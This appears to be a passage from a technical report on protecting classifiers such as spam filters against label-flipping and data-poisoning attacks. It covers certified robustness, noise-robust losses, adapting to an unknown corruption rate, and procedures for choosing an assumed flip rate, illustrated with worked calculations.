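These limits describe the worst possible data. For a particular message and training set, a filter may be safe against many more flips than the general limit suggests, and some methods can prove it. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) attach a *certificate* to each prediction, which is a number r such that the prediction is guaranteed to be the same if an attacker had changed any r of the training labels.

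The defender gets the certificate by adding noise on purpose:

1. Flip each training label independently with probability q.
2. Train a classifier on the result and let it vote on the new message.
3. Consider the votes over all possible random flips, and output the majority decision.
4. Calculate r from q and the share p of the vote that the winning side receives.

The rate q is not an estimate of ρ. The defender adds this noise to whatever errors the labels already contain, and the guarantee holds whether or not any of them are wrong. It works because added noise hides the attacker's changes. If two sets of labels differ in r places, their noisy versions are hard to tell apart when q is large, so the vote on one set cannot differ much from the vote on the other. A clear enough majority must then survive. The certificate covers every whole number r up to

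−ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q)].

Suppose 99% of the vote goes to spam. At q = 0.1 the formula gives 0.92, so it certifies no flips. At q = 0.3 it gives 4.76, which certifies four flips (own calculation). With the vote held at 99%, more noise appears to give more protection.

But the vote share p falls from 99% towards one half as q rises, because classifiers trained on noisier labels make more mistakes and agree less. Suppose a filter decides each kind of message by majority, and all 100 training messages of one kind are labelled "spam". The next table combines both effects for this filter, using a standard upper limit on the chance that the noise overturns the majority (own calculation).

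| Added noise q | Largest possible share of contrary votes | Certified flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁷⁰ | 21 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 17 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻²² | 14 |
| 0.3 | 0.00016 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 4 |

In this example, every increase in q weakens the guarantee without changing the filter. An attacker needs 50 flips to produce a tie for any q below one half. At best, the formula certifies less than half of the real protection. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a tighter calculation that certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote share, but it takes more computing.

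### What the certificates achieved

Training a classifier for every possible pattern of flips is infeasible, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score for a new message is a weighted sum of the training labels, which let them bound the vote share with a formula instead of drawing random flips. They took the features from networks trained on other data or without labels, because an attacker could otherwise corrupt the features too.

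They measured *certified accuracy*, the share of test examples that the classifier gets right with a certificate for at least r flips. This is a stricter test than the attacks in the earlier sections because the attacker can choose a different set of r flips for each test example. A single attack on the whole filter has to use the same flips for every message.

On images of handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST, the smoothed classifier reached 94.5% accuracy without attack, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. The 4.6-point gap reflects other differences besides the added noise. The defended classifier used least squares and features learned from the other eight digits, while the undefended one was a network trained on the task itself.

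On Dogfish, which has 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, a fairly crude attack could change the undefended network's answer on more than 99% of test images by flipping at most 23 training labels for each image. With q = 0.0001, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of test images. Its certified accuracy falls below 50% only at more than four times as many flips, over 5% of the training set.

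At this noise level, five out of six random draws flip none of the 1,800 labels (own calculation). The certificate depends on the tiny probability that the remaining draws produce votes for the losing class. To certify 23 flips, that class's share of the vote must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ (own calculation). Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a high-precision arithmetic library for such small numbers, and calculations for still smaller q required too much computation.

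On Dogfish, the IMDB film reviews and CIFAR-10, less noise (a lower q) gave certified protection against more label flips. On IMDB, accuracy without attack was 79.11% at q = 0.01 and 78.96% at q = 0.1, so the higher setting lowered accuracy by 0.15 points and also gave less certified protection. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that q should be lower the more easily a few flips can upset the original classifier. On such data, a high q leaves the votes close to chance.

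This contradicts the intuition that a user who fears more flips should assume more noise. In the linear version of smoothing, q mainly changes the proof, whereas raising µ in the corrected support vector machine changes the classifier itself. If the user fixes the features and the regularisation without looking at the labels, the exact number of flips needed to change a prediction is easy to find without noise. The user sorts the labels by how far flipping each one would move the score towards the other class, then counts how many of the largest moves it takes to cross the threshold (own derivation). The smoothing formula certifies nothing at q = 0, although the classifier may be just as safe there.

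The certificates also cover only attacks that are small compared with the 10% budget in the invented example. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, the classifier with q = 0.12 kept a certified accuracy of 50% up to 175 flipped labels, or 0.35% of the total. Its certified accuracy stayed above random guessing up to 427 flips.

### Votes from separate parts

A defender can also obtain certificates without adding noise, by dividing the training set into separate parts. Each message is assigned to a part by its content alone, so changing its label cannot move it to another part. One filter is trained on each part, and the filters vote. A flipped label can affect only the filter trained on that part, so it changes at most one vote. If 100 filters vote 80 to 20 for spam, an attacker has to change 30 votes to reach a tie, so the prediction is certain to survive 29 flipped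 labels (own calculation). This guarantee does not depend on how the filters learn, so it also covers large neural networks.

The number of parts takes the place of an assumed rate. With more parts, the attacker has to change more votes, but each filter learns from fewer messages and makes more mistakes. This lowers accuracy without attack and can also narrow the majority. As with q, a setting that looks more cautious can therefore certify fewer flips.

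Even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to hold only if the number of parts is more than twice the number of flips. To certify a prediction against 1,000 flips among 10,000 messages, the service would need at least 2,001 parts with fewer than five messages in each, which is too few to train a useful filter. A larger data set doesn't help if the attacker can still flip 10% of the labels, because the average part must still hold fewer than five messages. If the attacker could flip only 0.1%, each part could hold almost 500 messages (own calculation).

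## Whether protection must cost accuracy when nobody attacks

Many of the protective settings described so far have a premium. A short argument suggests that all of them must:

1. Protecting a classifier from wrong labels means limiting how much any one label can influence it.
2. The method cannot tell which labels are wrong, so it has to limit the correct ones too.
3. Correct labels carry information, so a classifier that makes less use of them is less accurate.

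The first step is broadly right for defences built into the learning method, because if one label could move the classifier by any amount, an attacker would need to change only one.

The second step is also true, but it leaves open how much accuracy is lost on correct data. A limit reduces accuracy only slightly if clean data rarely reach it, as with Anscombe's rules for rejecting outliers. *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (Dalalyan and Minasyan, 2020) estimates the centre of a cloud of points by giving less weight to points that together stretch the cloud further than clean data would. If the share of bad points shrinks fast enough as the data grow, the worst-case error approaches that of the plain average on clean data. The loss of accuracy then disappears, but in a setting where most of the danger has disappeared too. When µ is fixed at 10%, Huber's estimator still needs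 8.1% more clean readings than the average to be equally accurate.

The third step is the weakest. It holds for Huber's problem because the plain average already makes the best use of clean, normally distributed readings, so replacing it loses precision. Few classifiers use clean labels that well. With limited data, a flexible classifier also fits chance patterns in the sample, and limiting the influence of each label can reduce this overfitting.

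Suppose all labels are correct, each message has 300 features, and the two classes are round clouds of equal size with centres three standard deviations apart. One classifier uses only the class means, as the corrected support vector machine does when µ is near 0.5. A second classifier also estimates how the features vary together. The approximate error rates are as follows (own calculation).

| Training examples | Class means only | Means and covariances |
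| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 10% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

With 400 examples, the more restricted rule is far more accurate even though nobody attacks. With 10,000, the gap is so small that a slight departure from round classes could reverse it. The effect of protection on accuracy without attack, when measured on a small data set, may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on a large one.

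There is a better argument that protection must reduce accuracy when nobody attacks, and it doesn't depend on the influence of single labels. In Caramanis and Mannor's example with two candidate classifiers and a budget of 10%, the learner chooses between them by coin toss even when the labels are untouched, because an attack could have produced the same labels.

Even there, the learner can avoid losing accuracy when nobody attacks if it accepts a larger error under attack, 10% instead of 5%. It picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels, which does not require µ. With unlimited data and a perfect classifier among the candidates, that classifier's error is zero on untouched labels and at most 2ρ after an attack (own derivation). A learner that must commit to one classifier cannot guarantee less than 2ρ in general, so knowing the budget would not improve that guarantee.

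### Losses that need no rate

For symmetric random flips, some losses work without any µ. Take two classes, and suppose that for every prediction the losses for the two possible labels add up to the same constant A. If a share ρ of the labels flips, the average loss is

(1 − ρ) ℓ(right label) + ρ ℓ(wrong label) = (1 − 2ρ) ℓ(right label) + ρA.

The last term is the same for every classifier, and 1 − 2ρ is positive for any ρ below one half, so the classifier with the lowest average loss on correct labels also has the lowest average loss on the flipped ones. Correcting such a loss for an assumed rate µ would only rescale it and add a constant, so every µ below one half would give the same classifier (own derivation).

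The hinge loss fails this condition. At a score of 3 its two values add up to 4, and at a score of 0 they add up to 2. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, removed the floor at zero, which leaves

1 − y·f(x).

The two values of this *unhinged loss* always add up to 2. Apart from rescaling and added constants, it is the only convex loss that meets the condition. Convex losses are easier to minimise because, for linear and kernel classifiers, training cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The unhinged loss can fall without limit, so training also needs a penalty on large weights. Training with this penalty gives the class-mean rule again, and van Rooyen and colleagues proved that an ordinary support vector machine gives the same solution once its regularisation is strong enough.

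Removing µ therefore does not prevent the loss of accuracy when nobody attacks. If the classes are long and thin, the class-mean rule loses accuracy whether or not any labels are wrong, and the user no longer has a setting to limit this. Random flips also still make learning harder. A classifier's excess unhinged loss over the best possible is 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large on correct labels as on noisy ones, which is five times at ρ = 40%.

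Neural networks can use the mean absolute error, which equals 2(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the observed label. With c classes, the values of 1 − p for all possible labels add up to c − 1. *Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness* (Ding, Shu and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Ghosh and colleagues extended the symmetry condition to many classes and showed that this loss is robust. With ten classes and symmetric noise, the argument holds for any ρ below 90%.

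The drawback of the mean absolute error is slow learning. Networks usually train with cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the observed label. Cross-entropy pulls that label's score upwards with strength 1 − p, while the mean absolute error does so with strength p(1 − p). An untrained network with 100 classes gives each label a probability of about 1%, so the pull starts at about a hundredth of its strength under cross-entropy. Ding and colleagues note that networks trained with losses of this kind often learn too little from large data sets.

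Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between the two. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Adaptive Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, give its formula as

(1 − p^q)/q,

with a setting q between 0 and 1. Near 0 it behaves like cross-entropy, and at 1 it is the mean absolute error. The table shows the pull of one label, p^q · (1 − p), at two values of p (own calculation).

| Setting q | Label has p = 1% | Label has p = 50% |
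| --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Here q plays the same role as µ. A higher q protects more against wrong labels that contradict the network's predictions, but it also slows learning from correct labels that contradict them. The best q depends on ρ, and Shu and colleagues adjust q during training using a small set of correctly labelled examples.

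Mean absolute error also pushes the predicted probabilities to extremes. For messages that the network cannot tell apart, the average loss is a straight line in the predicted spam probability p, so it is lowest at 0 or 1, whichever matches the majority label (own derivation). If 60% of such messages are spam, the network gives them all a spam probability of 100%. Classifying them as spam is still the more accurate choice, but a service that deletes mail only when it is 95% sure can't rely on that probability. Mean absolute error also doesn't protect against an attacker who flips most of the labels for one kind of message, because the symmetry argument covers only random flips.

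### Running an estimator at several rates

Even when an estimator needs µ, a user can avoid choosing a single value. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, consider any estimator whose error is at most f(µ) when ρ does not exceed µ, where f is a known function that grows with µ. If ρ exceeds µ, the error can be arbitrarily large. Their method runs the estimator at several values of µ and draws an interval extending f(µ) on either side of each answer. It then adds the intervals one at a time, from the highest µ down, for as long as they all share at least one point, and returns any shared point.

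Suppose a chemist wants to know a concentration and gets these answers (invented figures).

| Assumed rate µ | Guaranteed error f(µ) | Answer | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.8 | 10.5 | 9.7 to 11.3 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 10.3 | 9.9 to 10.7 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 10.1 | 9.9 to 10.3 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.5 to 9.7 |

The intervals for 40%, 20% and 10% overlap from 9.9 to 10.3. The interval for 5% lies outside this range, so more than 5% of the readings must be bad. The chemist reports 10.1. If ρ is really 20%, the concentration could be as high as 10.7, and the reported value is off by at most 0.6.

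In general the error is at most 2f(ρ). Every interval for a rate of ρ or more contains the true value, so these intervals share a point and the search continues down to ρ or lower. The reported answer and the true value then both lie in the interval for ρ, which is 2f(ρ) wide. Jain and colleagues also proved that no rule for combining the answers can guarantee a factor below 2.

Finding a point that all the regions share can be hard when the answer consists of many numbers. A simpler rule compares the answers in pairs and takes the lowest µ whose answer differs from the answer at each higher rate by no more than the sum of the two guaranteed errors. This rule is a form of Lepski's method, a general technique for choosing among estimators, and it raises the guaranteed error to 3f(ρ). Dalalyan and Minasyan also use this method, and for any ρ below about 28% they reach an error of the same order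 as with a known rate.

A factor of 2 or 3 can itself weaken the guarantee substantially. If only 5% of the chemist's readings were bad, the search would guarantee an error of at most 0.2, the same as setting µ to 10%. The search improves the guarantee only if f(µ), for the µ the user would otherwise have chosen, is more than two or three times f(ρ).

Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, writes that knowing the share of corrupted data, ρ, mostly doesn't matter much for estimation. An exception is when the spread of the clean data is also unknown. Suppose 90% of the readings are 0 and 10% are 21. The true value could always be 0, with a tenth of the readings corrupt, or all the readings could be genuine, with a mean of 2.1. An estimator could get either case right if it were given the spread or ρ, but without both it must get one of them wrong,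 as Jain and colleagues show with a similar example. Labels pose the same problem when a tenth of them could be errors or genuine exceptions.

The method also depends on knowing f, so it cannot be used with most of the classifiers in this report. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with deep networks, forward correction still fitted wrong labels even when given the exact flip probabilities, so there is no reliable f(µ) to compare. Jain and colleagues leave regression and gradient descent (the usual way to train a network) as open questions.

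### When a learner chooses what it sees

Adaptation is provably impossible for some goals. In a *bandit problem*, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. The learner's *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with always picking the best action. In the linear version, the expected reward is a weighted sum of d features of the action.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, let an attacker see each action and then change the reward the learner observes. The attack budget B limits the sum of all changes. If the learner knows B, it can keep its regret over K rounds to the order of d√K + dB, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that if B is unknown and an algorithm's regret without corruption is at most R on every problem, a budget of the order of R/d is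 enough to make the algorithm lose a fixed amount per round on some problem.

An example with eleven advertisements and a million rounds shows why. The figures are this report's own, and the reasoning follows their proof. The first advertisement earns 25 cents per showing and the other ten earn 12.5 cents, so each showing of one of the ten adds 12.5 cents of regret. An algorithm with an expected regret of at most $20,000 can therefore show those ten at most 160,000 times in total on average. At least one of them appears at most 16,000 times on average, and with probability at least one half it appears fewer than 32,000 times.

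Suppose that this advertisement actually earns 37.5 cents, and an attacker hides 25 cents of that whenever the learner shows it. The learner sees the same earnings as before, so it behaves the same way. By hiding up to $8,000, the attacker makes it lose about $121,000 with a probability of at least one half. An algorithm whose regret without an attack is $80,000 tries the other advertisements more often, so the attacker would have to hide $32,000 for the same attack.

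Protection here adds regret because it requires more exploration. An algorithm that rarely tries the apparently worse actions does well without an attack, but an attacker needs to corrupt only a few observations to falsify the little it learns about them. He et al. give an algorithm that takes an assumed budget as input and matches the limit up to logarithmic factors. With an assumed budget of √K, or 1,000 for K = 1,000,000 rounds, its regret without an attack is still of the best possible order, so moderate protection adds little regret. Assuming a much larger budget raises the regret without an attack.

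Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a version in which the learner picks two options and a user says which is better. An attacker who has seen the pair and the true answer can flip it. If the number of flips B over T rounds is known, regret grows as d√T + dB, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general, up to logarithmic factors. If B is unknown, their algorithm uses an assumed number of flips, and the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker exceeds it. They take the trade-off between regret without attack and tolerance to flips from He and colleagues, and do not prove it separately for flipped preferences.

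In both papers, the trade-off arises only when the attacker sees the learner's choice first. If the attacker must choose the corruption for all actions in advance, and the budget counts the largest change to any action in each round, a learner can adapt to an unknown budget with almost no loss. A bandit learner can then randomise its choice, so the attacker must spend budget without knowing which action it will take.

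The trade-off does not apply directly to a filter that trains on a fixed set of reports, because the filter's decisions do not affect which labels are available. It is more relevant to a service that gets reports only on the messages it delivers. To find out whether it wrongly blocks some kind of mail, that service has to deliver a few examples, and a handful of false reports can then outweigh the honest ones.

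### Good estimates with unknown precision

The median of a set of readings can be computed without choosing µ. For normal readings with a known spread of 1, its error is of the order of 1/√n + ρ, which is the best possible order even for someone who knows ρ. But a user who doesn't know ρ can't work out how large that error is. Luo and Gao (2024) proved in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* that if a confidence interval has to remain valid for any contamination up to 5%, its length must be at least of the order of 1/√(log n), even when all the readings are clean.

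The reason is that clean readings can look like contaminated ones from a different curve. Suppose a million clean readings have a true centre of 0. If the centre were 0.01, an attacker who controls 5% of the data could make the readings follow the same curve out to about 5.1 standard deviations. A million readings would hardly ever include one beyond that point, so an honest interval must usually include both 0 and 0.01. The next table compares this undetectable shift with the length of an ordinary 95% interval (own calculation).

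| Clean readings | Ordinary interval | Shift that 5% contamination could hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0.0039 | 0.010 |
| 100 million | 0.00039 | 0.0086 |

A hundred times as much data makes the ordinary interval ten times shorter but reduces the hidden shift by only 14%. A statistician who merely suspects contamination must widen the interval to allow for this shift, even if the data are clean.

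*Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can shift the true values behind some readings but can't alter the measurement noise. Even then, not knowing ρ makes intervals longer, though it still doesn't worsen the best order of error for an estimate. If the noise level is also unknown, the intervals' length can shrink no faster than n^(−1/8), so halving the length takes at least 256 times as much data (own calculation).

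Cho, Luo and Gao (2025) found a similar loss of accuracy when estimating a share from yes-or-no answers, a problem closer to that of label frequencies (*Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*). In a related model of random networks with some corrupted nodes, they proved that confidence intervals cannot adapt to an unknown corruption rate at all, although the best estimates are as precise as in the yes-or-no problem.

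### Which goals allow adaptation

A learner can adapt to the true rate ρ when the user wants a single answer whose error may grow with ρ. If the estimator has a known error guarantee at each rate, the user does not need to choose µ, and the guarantee worsens by at most a constant factor. Choosing a classifier that disagrees with few labels also works without µ when data are plentiful and the candidates include a perfect classifier.

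Adaptation fails when the user also wants to know how far off the answer is, or wants nearly the lowest possible regret while an attacker watches each choice. In both cases an attack can make a bad situation look exactly like a clean one, so the learner has to prepare for an attack even if it never comes. A mail service might therefore train a good filter without knowing ρ, but it could not promise its users a particular accuracy without a limit on ρ from outside the training labels.

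## Ways of choosing the rate

An engineer whose method takes µ as an input still has to enter a number before training. At least five procedures can supply one.

| Procedure | What it needs | What it optimises | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise µ while accuracy stays acceptable | An estimate of accuracy, and a floor or a weight | Caution, at a limited premium | It ignores how much protection a higher µ gives |
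| Weigh premium against protection | Accuracy with and without an attack, and the chance of one | Average accuracy | The chance and the attack may both be guesses |
| Tune on trusted data | Correct labels that an attacker cannot reach | Accuracy on the current data | It prepares for no attack that is still to come |
| Learn the rate with the model | A model of how labels flip | Fit to the observed labels | It can take an attacker's labels for correct ones |
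| Bound the rate from outside | An audit and a count of accounts | Nothing by itself | The bound is not yet a value for µ |

### Raising µ until accuracy suffers

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov suggested two rules for their kernel correction in 2011. The user can raise µ for as long as the estimated accuracy stays acceptable, or can choose the µ that maximises

accuracy + c · µ,

where c is a weight that the user picks.

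Setting the weight c implies a judgement about the chance of an attack, even if the user never states it. The invented filter from the start has an accuracy without attack of 98% at µ = 2% and 96% at µ = 20%. With c = 0.5, the 18-point rise in µ counts as much as 9 points of accuracy, so the user would accept a loss of up to 9 points without attack in return for it. The protection in that example is 11 points, which justifies a 9-point loss only if the chance of an attack is at least 45%. If the protection were 3 points, the chance would have to be at least 75% (own calculation). If a higher µ gave no protection, even a certain attack would not justify a positive c, yet the rule would still raise µ.

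The rule also depends on how the user measures caution. In the kernel correction, the shrinking has strength S = 4µ(1 − µ). If the user rewards µ, raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 adds the same bonus as raising it from 0.25 to 0.45, but S grows by 0.56 in the first step and 0.24 in the second (own calculation). A user who rewards S instead can therefore get a different classifier from the same data.

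An accuracy floor limits how much accuracy is lost when there is no attack. In the example, the engineer picks µ = 20% with a floor of 95%, and µ = 2% with a floor of 97%. But the rule picks the largest µ that meets the floor, even if the last increase in µ adds no protection. It works best when raising µ barely reduces accuracy, as with 300 features and 400 examples.

Both rules need a sound estimate of accuracy, which cross-validation cannot give once an attack has altered the held-back labels. With 1,000 held-back examples, a measured accuracy of 96% also has a standard error of 0.6 points (own calculation), so chance partly determines whether a setting passes a floor half a point lower.

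### Premium, protection and the chance of an attack

The engineer can instead state the chance of an attack openly. Suppose a low setting gives 95% accuracy without attack and 70% under attack, and a high setting gives 92% and 88%. The premium is 3 points and the protection 18. The high setting has the better average accuracy if the chance of an attack exceeds

premium / (premium + protection) = 3/21,

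or 1 in 7. At a chance of 1 in 10, the low setting averages 92.5% and the high one 91.6%. At 1 in 5, the averages are 90.0% and 91.2%.

The break-even chance of an attack falls if errors under attack are more serious than ordinary ones, for instance because they let fraudulent invoices through. If they are three times as serious, it drops to 1 in 19. It rises if the real attack is weaker than the one in the test. If the attack leaves the low setting at 90% accuracy and the high one at 91%, the high setting is better only when the chance of an attack is above 3 in 4 (own calculations).

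Two other rules don't use the probability of an attack. The worst-case rule picks the setting with the higher minimum accuracy, which is the high setting, at 88% against 70%. *Minimax regret* measures how far each setting could fall short of the best setting for what actually happens, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. This is also the high setting, which can fall short by only 3 points, while the low setting can fall short by 18. Both rules would pick the high setting even if the chance of an attack were 1 in 100, although it would then be 2.8 points less accurate on average than the low setting.

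The rules part ways once there is a middle setting (own calculation).

| Setting | Without attack | Under attack | Largest regret | Best on average if the chance of attack is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 95% | 70% | 18 points | below 1 in 17 |
| Middle | 94% | 86% | 2 points | between 1 in 17 and 1 in 2 |
| High | 92% | 88% | 3 points | above 1 in 2 |

The high setting still has the best worst-case accuracy, but the middle setting now has the lowest maximum regret. The middle setting also has the highest average accuracy for any probability of attack from about 6% to 50%, so an engineer who can only place that probability between 10% and 40% needs no better estimate. It is worth testing several settings before arguing about the probability.

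A weakness of minimax regret is that adding a setting the engineer will not use can change the choice between the others. For example, a fourth setting with 80% accuracy without attack and 90% under attack would have a largest regret of 15 points, so it would not be chosen. But it would raise the best result under attack to 90%, which would increase the middle setting's largest regret to 4 points and change the choice from the middle setting to the high one (own calculation).

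The chance of an attack may also depend on the setting. An engineer who expects an attack in one training round out of ten will choose the low setting over the high one. That choice will be wrong if the first successful attack brings the spammers back and attacks then come in one round out of five. For a service attacked as often as Gmail, an estimate below 1 in 7 would be hard to justify.

### Tuning on trusted data

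Trusted data are correctly labelled examples that an attacker cannot change. A user who has such data can train at several values of µ and keep the value that gives the best results on them. The user then doesn't have to guess whether an attack has happened, because its effect would show up in those results.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, studied this procedure for the strength of regularisation. They added (e^λ/2) · ‖w‖² to the training loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and a higher λ means a stronger penalty. They wrote the contest between attacker and defender as a *bilevel* problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

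1. In the inner problem, training finds the weights that minimise the penalised loss on the poisoned training data.
2. In the outer problem, the defender chooses λ to minimise the loss of those weights on trusted data, while the attacker chooses the poisoned examples to maximise the same loss.

Each change to λ or the poisoned examples in the outer problem changes the result of training. To avoid retraining to completion each time, they ran a limited number of training steps and worked backwards through them to calculate how a small change in λ or in a poisoned example would affect the final loss. The method may stop at a locally best solution, so the attacks are strong but not certain to be the worst possible.

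The attacker in this work knows everything about the defence, including the trusted data. To poison the data, the attacker copies training examples, flips the copies' labels and then alters their features, which gives more power than label flipping alone.

The 2020 experiments used three pairs of image classes: the digits 0 and 8, T-shirts and pullovers, and dogs and fish. Each pair had 512 training examples, 171 trusted ones and up to 85 poisoned ones. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) used training sets of 5,000 examples, with 500 or 1,000 trusted ones, and the attacker replaced up to 35% of the training data. Its pairs were the digits 0 and 8, trousers and pullovers, and aeroplanes and frogs. Both studies tested logistic regression and small neural networks and averaged their results over ten random splits of the data.

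The experiments gave similar results. With little or no regularisation, the classifiers were accurate without an attack, but their error rose sharply under one. In the 2020 network for dogs and fish, the error reached 12% when 16.6% of the data was poisoned. A very high constant λ kept the error nearly stable under attack but made the classifier clearly less accurate without one. Tuning λ on trusted data gave about the same accuracy without an attack as the best of the other settings, and its error under strong attacks was close to that of the high constant. The tuned λ rose with the number of poisoned examples, and in the 2023 experiments it then levelled off.

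Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that no constant chosen in advance works well both with and without an attack. When they chose λ for logistic regression by cross-validation on clean data and kept that value under attack, the attacks were very effective. A service that tunes µ once, during a quiet period, should expect the same. It needs to retune µ at every retraining, and most of the accuracy loss from protection then occurs only during an attack.

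Neither study tested an assumed flip rate, so it is unclear how far their results apply to µ. They should apply best to the kernel correction, where µ penalises uneven weights. There the best µ probably also rises with the strength of the attack, and a levelling-off would be natural because the classifier approaches the class-mean rule as µ nears one half. For the unbiased loss there is no reason to expect a rise, since a higher µ gives each label more influence. Tuning on trusted data can still find the best µ for such a method, though it may be low. Tuning will also show whether every µ fails, as can happen with methods that discard high-loss examples.

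The amount of trusted data needed depends on how large a difference in accuracy the user has to detect. Suppose two settings disagree on 22% of messages, and one is right on 20% and the other on the other 2%. With about two dozen trusted messages, the 18-point gap is twice its standard error. Reaching that threshold takes about 300 messages if the settings disagree on 7% and the gap is 3 points, and about 1,200 if they disagree on 3% and the gap is 1 point (own calculation). A small set can therefore reveal a serious attack but not a one-point difference in accuracy. It can also miss a narrow attack. If the spammer's fake invoice makes up 0.2% of the mail, a random set of 171 messages has a 71% chance of containing none (own calculation).

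More trusted data did not always help in the 2023 experiments. With tuned regularisation, smaller trusted sets gave lower test errors on the digit and clothing data, but higher errors on the aeroplane and frog data. The attacker in these tests also used the trusted set to design poison that works on new data. A larger set could therefore also help the attacker, but only one who can see it.

Random label errors in the trusted data do little harm to the ranking of the settings, as in cross-validation, but an attacker can change the ranking with very few well-placed ones. Suppose two filters, one that resists an attack and one corrupted by it, differ only on a type of invoice that makes up 2% of the mail. A set of 500 trusted messages contains about ten such invoices, and if six of the ten carry the attacker's label, tuning picks the corrupted filter (own calculation). The trusted set must therefore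 be labelled by people who don't rely on user reports and can recognise a good fake.

### Learning the rate along with the model

A user without trusted data can treat the flip rate as one more unknown and learn it from the training labels. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters (Long Version)* (2013) describes a version that Bootkrajang and Kabán published in 2012. Each example has a hidden true label, which depends on its features in the usual way for logistic regression. A flip probability for each pair of classes then links the hidden label to the observed one. For two classes this is forward correction with the rates left open:

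P(label "spam") = (1 − µ₊) · p + µ₋ · (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the message really is spam.

One way to fit such a model is to alternate between estimating µ and refitting the classifier. Suppose the noise is symmetric, the current µ is 5%, and a message labelled "not spam" has a 99% chance of being spam according to its features. The chance that its label is wrong is then 0.99 · 0.05 / (0.99 · 0.05 + 0.01 · 0.95), or 84% (own calculation). The program calculates this chance for every message, takes the average as the new µ, refits the classifier, and repeats until neither µ nor the classifier changes.

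A Bayesian version adds a prior, a distribution that expresses what the user believes about the rate before seeing the labels. An engineer who once found 5 wrong labels among 100 can base the prior on that. Thousands of informative labels will outweigh the prior, but if several rates fit the labels equally well, their relative probabilities still depend on it. In the earlier example of kinds of message with 90% and 10% spam labels, every rate from 0 to 10% fits equally well. A user who first considers all rates below 50% equally likely will end up considering all rates below 10% equally likely, with an average of 5%, however many messages arrive (own calculation).

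Logistic regression avoids this by assuming a shape for p. Its p must approach 0 and 1 far from the boundary, so if 10% of the labels there still contradict the predicted class, the model attributes them to noise. *Boosting in the presence of label noise* (2013) notes that the same construction works with any classifier that outputs class probabilities, and lists robust Gaussian-process classifiers among the existing methods. A Gaussian process puts a prior on the score function and so allows many smooth shapes for p. The learned rate should therefore depend more on the priors.

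Deep networks restrict p even less. *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels* (2014) adds a layer of flip probabilities after the network's output. At first this layer flips no labels, and the network learns the noise together with the classes. Training later adjusts the layer too, with regularisation that helps to move the noise out of the network. In *Learning Deep Networks from Noisy Labels with Dropout Regularization*, Jindal and Nokleby (2017) regularised such a layer with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The learned flip probabilities were too high, and they called this noise model "pessimistic", but their method still did better than earlier ways of learning the noise in nearly all cases. The µ that works best evidently need not be the most accurate estimate of ρ.

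All these models suit random flips because they assume that a flip depends only on the true class and not on the input, as the 2014 paper states explicitly. An attacker can exploit this assumption. In the majority-vote example, 1,000 flips overturned 19 of 100 kinds of message and left 80 untouched. The untouched kinds contain no contrary labels, so a flexible model with one flip rate fits them best at µ = 0. It can fit the overturned kinds as mixtures of spam and legitimate mail. The learned rate is therefore zero, although ρ is 10% (own calculation). A strong prior could keep µ higher, but that would reflect the engineer's caution rather than the labels.

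Tests with random label flips make such methods look safer than they are. *BadLabel* (2023) introduced a harder test by extending label-flipping attacks from two-class linear models to deep networks with many classes.

### Bounds from outside the training labels

The limit on ρ can also come from a manual check, in which an expert draws a random sample of the training data and counts the wrong labels. If 149 checked labels are all correct, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 2% of the whole set is mislabelled. If 6 out of 300 are wrong, the estimate is 2% and the upper limit is about 3.9% (own calculations).

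More precise estimates of the error rate require more expert checks. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, counted the checks needed to measure the error rate of 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya to within 2 percentage points. Two standard methods with strict guarantees needed over 4,000. A common approximation needed 1,481, but it used the true variance, which an auditor would not know. Their own method needed a median of 603. It uses earlier checks to predict which groups of records are most uncertain, has the expert check those groups more often, and corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. The expert can stop as soon as the interval around the estimate is narrow enough.

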